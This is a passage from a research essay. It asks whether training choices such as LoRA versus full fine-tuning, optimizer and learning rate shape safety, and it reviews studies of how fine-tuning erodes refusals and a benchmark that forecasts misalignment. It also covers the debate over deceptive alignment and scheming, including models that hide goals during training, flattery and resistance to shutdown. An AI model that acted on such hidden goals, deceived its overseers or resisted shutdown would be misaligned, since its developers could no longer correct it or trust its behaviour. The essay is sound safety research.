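These models had equal training budgets but different losses. The choice of data changed the unsafe rate by up to 25 points and the refusal rate by up to 38 points. With the mixed data, Qwen gave more unsafe answers than Llama but refused fewer harmless requests.

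### Adapters and full fine-tuning

The emergent-misalignment study used only LoRA, as did most of the AsFT experiments. Yang and colleagues report that the AsFT penalty also worked when they fine-tuned all the weights. Springer and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two small models, using seven datasets. A judge rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

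| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
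| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Training Llama with LoRA on instructions selected to weaken safety had almost no effect on its harmfulness, but training it on risky financial advice made it more harmful with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Llama's harmfulness score hardly changed after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, although Springer and colleagues state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Training on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63.

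The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. The LoRA runs lasted three epochs and the full fine-tuning runs lasted one, both used the same learning rate for a given model, and the results don't include task loss. The LoRA models might, for example, have learned the financial advice more thoroughly.

Springer and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the weights in directions that affect safety. With full fine-tuning, this movement was generally larger for the datasets that did the most damage, except for the selected instructions. With LoRA, it wasn't clearly related to how much damage a dataset did. They suggest that LoRA adds new strong directions to the weight matrices, which makes measurements made on the original model less reliable.

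Image generators provide a separate comparison. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, studied models that developers had altered to stop them from producing, for example, nudity or violence. Fine-tuning on harmless images often brought the unwanted content back. For most of the more robust safety methods, LoRA preserved safety better than full fine-tuning did, while methods that were weak to begin with failed either way. Their benchmark measures robustness by

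$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}},$$

where Δ*h* is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. The score depends heavily on the units. A rise of five percentage points gives 0.007 if Δ*h* is 5, and 0.49 if Δ*h* is 0.05. The paper's safety formula treats harmfulness as a percentage, which suggests the first reading. A small loss of safety would then bring *R* close to zero. The benchmark also doesn't match methods on how well they learn the new images, and removing a concept from an image generator differs from teaching a language model to refuse.

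LoRA could also hide an effect of the optimizer. Qu and colleagues found that LoRA narrowed the gap between Adam and Muon when they fine-tuned Adam-pretrained models. If the same holds for refusals, an experiment that uses only LoRA might find little difference between optimizers even if full fine-tuning would produce a large one.

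## Whether training details can predict safety-relevant properties

If training settings influence how a model behaves, developers might be able to predict its behaviour from its recipe, the full set of those settings. They could then reject a risky recipe before paying for the training run. The argument that such prediction is possible has four premises, each of which could be false.

### The argument for prediction

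The argument assumes that models can fit the same training examples equally well and still differ in safety. That assumption would be wrong if all such models gave about the same share of harmful answers. Experiments with different random seeds have shown differences in ordinary accuracy between equally well-fitting models, but the evidence for differences in safety is weaker. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference to emergent misalignment on broad sets of questions when training loss was similar.

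For training details to predict safety, runs of the same recipe must also differ less from each other than from runs of other recipes. Suppose AdamW models give 10% unsafe answers on average, Muon models give 13%, and the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points. A randomly chosen Muon model will give more unsafe answers than a randomly chosen AdamW model 76% of the time. If the standard deviation is 10 points, that figure drops to 58%, and knowing the optimizer hardly helps predict which model is safer.

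For training details to predict safety-relevant properties, the differences a recipe produces must also affect safety-relevant behaviour. A higher stable rank or a flatter minimum doesn't help predict refusals if the model still refuses the same requests. This premise would be refuted, at least for the behaviours measured, if a large comparison of optimizers at matched loss found no difference in behaviour. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison on language models.

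Finally, the relation has to hold at new scales and on new data. If the recipe that is safer in small models were more dangerous in large ones, small experiments would mislead developers. Such reversals do happen with other properties, such as how Muon and AdamW models rank after 4-bit quantization.

### Rankings, rates and hidden goals

The easiest prediction is a ranking of training recipes, for example that models trained with SAM will keep more of their refusals than models trained without it. Testing such a ranking requires several runs of each recipe. The measurements can be somewhat biased, as long as the bias is the same for every recipe.

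Predicting how often a model will give unsafe answers is harder than predicting how models will rank on safety. A forecast that a model will give 13% unsafe answers is wrong if the judge counts too many answers as unsafe, even when the ranking is right. Checking such forecasts requires many models and a test whose questions resemble what users will ask.

The hardest property to predict is a hidden goal, which a model conceals during training and acts on later. Suppose one model in 1,000 has such a goal, and a predictor flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a hidden goal. Even to estimate those two rates, researchers would need confirmed cases that arose in ordinary training. They can deliberately build models with hidden goals to test detection methods, but they can't learn from those models which settings would produce a hidden goal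 by accident.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to predict coarse statistics of training and average behaviour, and to fail in some special cases. If they are right, theory could eventually help predict rankings and rates, but it may remain unable to predict a rare hidden goal, because such a goal isn't an average.

### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing work, but it predicts from the fine-tuning data instead of the training settings. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as deception, flattery or resistance to shutdown. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

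They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and sampled 20 responses per question before and after fine-tuning. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose the misaligned answer significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than the same model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless data. The test set paired the five most capable models with datasets the forecaster had not seen. Failures emerged in 95 of its 426 cases.

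Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often this kind of failure emerged in the training cases;
- how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure, as scored by a language model that reads another model's report on the data;
- the highest such score across all kinds of failure;
- how often the model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

The table compares it with other methods. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

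| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All four numbers, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| The same numbers, given to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Frequency of the failure and the model's initial rate | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Frequency of the failure only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the task | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Best of 17 prompted language models | 0.653 | – |
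| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 | – |

The forecaster is clearly better than chance, but part of its score comes from information about which failures are common. Forecasts that use only that information score better than every language model given only the ordinary prompt. Always forecasting 22%, the share of test cases in which failures emerged, would give a Brier score of 0.173, and the full forecaster reduces that error by less than a quarter.

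Reading the data helps most with identifying dangerous datasets. Among cases with the same kind of failure, a prediction based only on how often that failure occurs can't distinguish one dataset from another, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The full forecaster's AUROC is about 0.79. Reading the data adds nothing when the cases all share the same dataset. Chen and colleagues therefore call the forecaster "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator".

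### Multiple-choice answers and behaviour

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, before fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data led to less misalignment than the unfiltered data in all four models they tested, but the difference was at most 0.3 percentage points in three of them. With GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random worked better.

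They then tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one language model holds a long conversation with the target and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero once the analysis accounts for similarity between conversations about the same failure.

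This is only weak evidence that the filter fails, because the unfiltered data did very little harm in the first place. When 10% of the examples were deliberately sycophantic, filtering reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice test by 26% in one model and 59% in another. A more serious problem is that all the forecasts were scored against multiple-choice answers, so their accuracy for behaviour in open conversation is unknown.

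The benchmark is also limited to supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning, pretraining and much larger datasets remain untested.

### What optimizer settings would add

Chen and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters per open model for every dataset. Most of these models were trained with LoRA adapters of rank 16, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 32. For OpenAI's models, the company's fine-tuning service chose everything except the number of epochs. The forecaster would therefore give the same probability whether someone fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.001. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on a benchmark that varied only the hyperparameters.

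We can't estimate how much the settings could improve the forecasts from the variation in outcomes across the training cases. The dataset accounted for 33% of that variation, the model for 19% and the kind of failure for 8%. The other 40% came from interactions between model and dataset, mixed with noise. The settings hardly varied, and where they did, their effect is included in the model's share.

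An extended benchmark would have to change how it defines emergence. Suppose that at a low learning rate, the threshold set by training on harmless data is 1 point, and a bad dataset raises the rate of misaligned answers by 4 points. At a high learning rate, the threshold might be 9 points and the increase from the bad dataset 8. The failure would count as emerging only at the low learning rate, although the model trained at the high one behaves worse. Forecasting the rate of misaligned answers directly would avoid this problem.

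Training settings might improve the forecasts simply by indicating how thoroughly a model will learn the data. That would be useful to a developer, who doesn't need to compare models at equal loss, but it would not show that the optimizer has an implicit bias towards safe or unsafe solutions.

### Path dependence and deceptive models

Researchers have also tried to predict hidden goals from theory. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is a reason for concern. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has a different goal and expects good behaviour to help it achieve that goal later. During training, it acts exactly like a model that shares its developers' aims. Which kind of model training produces therefore depends on implicit bias, which Hubinger says researchers understand poorly.

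Hubinger considers whether training has high path dependence, where runs of the same procedure can produce very different models depending on what each learns along the way, or low path dependence, where similar procedures converge to essentially the same solution. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites BERT models that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD's results resemble random sampling. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but says the truth could lie in between.

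The grokking evidence has since weakened, because AdamW and Muon networks that learned the same arithmetic represented the numbers differently. The optimizer can also matter when path dependence is low. In the two-weight model, gradient descent and sign descent reach different solutions, but each reaches the same one every time it starts from zero. Training settings are most useful for prediction in cases like this, where the result varies between recipes but not between runs of the same recipe. If path dependence is high, one would also have to inspect the model during training.

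Hubinger argues that deception is likely whether path dependence is high or low. Under high path dependence, he expects a model to start with goals that only roughly match what its developers want. Its knowledge of the world, including of its own training, improves faster than those goals do. Training could correct the goals gradually, but he thinks performance would improve at once if they became long-term goals, because the model would then have a reason to use everything it knows about what the developers want. After that, correcting the goals would no longer improve performance.

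This story depends on gradient descent taking the steepest path, but which direction is steepest depends on the norm, and different optimizers use different norms. The story also depends on the order in which a model learns things. Spectral descent can learn weak directions as fast as strong ones, so Muon might change whether a model first develops goals or knowledge of its training. This is only a guess, because no measurement connects the singular directions in those experiments with goals.

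Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares a bias towards simple models with a bias towards fast ones. He defines simplicity by the length of the code needed to specify the model, and argues that it favours deception because almost any simple long-term goal can lead a model to deceive, whereas an honest model has to encode what its developers want. Speed, the amount of computation needed for an answer, favours honesty because a deceptive model has to work out each time that it should act as its developers want. He expects the simplicity bias to be stronger, citing one translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

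That result shows that choosing the smallest possible network is a bad idea, but we can infer little from it about how much reasoning a large network does. A deceptive model's advantage in simplicity may also be small. It still has to represent what its developers want in order to imitate it, so an honest model may need only a little extra code that points to the same representation. Carlsmith also weighs simplicity and speed in *Scheming AIs* (2023), and complains that discussions are often vague about what simplicity means and how SGD selects for it.

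### The dispute over counting arguments

Carlsmith writes that some version of a counting argument underlies most other arguments for expecting scheming, his term for this kind of deception. The argument is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would make an honest model perform well, so training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal. He prefers a looser version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously, and admits that this version is "not especially principled".

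Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks almost always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems and generalized, even though almost every function that fits those 992 problems gets most of the others wrong. They conclude that counting possibilities provides no evidence about which one training will produce.

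Defenders answer that the argument should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose ten bits describe a network. A rule that fixes three of them leaves 2⁷ = 128 possible settings, and a rule that fixes eight leaves 2² = 4. If every setting is equally likely, the simpler rule is 32 times as likely. Counting this way favours simple rules and no longer predicts overfitting.

This answers the parody but doesn't establish the original conclusion, which also requires showing that deceptive goals take up more of weight space than honest ones and that training samples this space roughly in proportion to volume. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support the sampling claim for small digit classifiers. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a language model's weight space any goal takes up.

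*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until one specifies how to choose the chord. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how one describes the space of goals, so the essay recommends studying the process that selects them. That seems right. Its author still accepts counting as some evidence.

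Belrose and Pope also claim that measured biases count against scheming. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also gives a very low estimate, and argues that deception requires several properties at once, beginning with goal-directed behaviour.

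A probability of 0.1% seems far too low on this evidence. Researchers measured the preference for smooth functions mostly in small networks and simple tasks. A change that looks sudden to a user could also be a gradual response to an internal feature such as "nobody is checking". The preference also depends on the optimizer, since networks trained with Adam or Muon showed less simplicity bias than networks trained with SGD in several experiments.

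An optimizer with less simplicity bias should be safer if simplicity favours deception, as Hubinger argues, but more dangerous if a preference for smooth functions prevents scheming, as Belrose and Pope argue. Hubinger uses simplicity to mean code length, while Belrose and Pope use it to mean smoothness, and neither is the same as the straight decision boundaries and low-rank solutions in the optimizer experiments. The measured biases therefore can't yet settle the dispute or show which optimizer makes a hidden goal more likely.

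### Missing details and interacting settings

Outsiders usually lack the information to predict a commercial model's behaviour from its training, because developers rarely publish the optimizer, learning-rate schedule or weight decay. Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasting could help outside auditors, and mention a proposal that developers publish their training data but not their weights. The data alone would be enough for their forecaster, but not for one that also used the training settings.

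Settings also interact, as batch size and weight decay do with the learning rate, so researchers can't just test them one at a time. Testing every combination of five settings at three values each takes 243 recipes, or 1,215 runs with five seeds per recipe. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will separate the effects of hyperparameters from the rest of training, which would make many of these runs unnecessary. They also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

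A predictor fitted to AdamW models may fail on Muon models, and developers have begun to train large models, such as Moonlight, with Muon. In one small image classifier, sharpness tracked calibration error during training with SGD but not with Muon. A rule that flatter models forget less or keep their refusals better could also fail with Muon.

### A test with forecasts registered in advance

A more convincing test would have researchers publish their forecasts before training the models those forecasts cover. They could choose twelve pretraining recipes that vary the optimizer, peak learning rate and weight decay, and train each with five seeds on the same data. Every model would then get the same safety training, followed by the same fine-tuning on several narrow datasets. The researchers would fit a predictor to eight recipes, then publish a predicted ranking of the other four and a predicted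 rate of unsafe answers for each. Random guessing would put four recipes in the right order one time in 24.

Researchers should compare the predictor with a baseline that uses only the data and the losses. If adding the training settings doesn't improve the predictions, the settings affect safety only through how well the model learns, at least within the range tested. Researchers should also compare models at the same pretraining loss and the same fine-tuning loss. They should choose each run's length in advance so that it reaches the target loss at the end of its learning-rate schedule.

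With five seeds, researchers could detect only fairly large effects. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, a gap of less than about 4 points between two recipe averages could easily be chance. The tests should include long conversations as well as multiple-choice questions, and some of the registered forecasts should concern a larger model and a different kind of fine-tuning data. This design could test forecasts of rankings and rates, but not of hidden goals, because researchers would have no reliable way to check which models had them.
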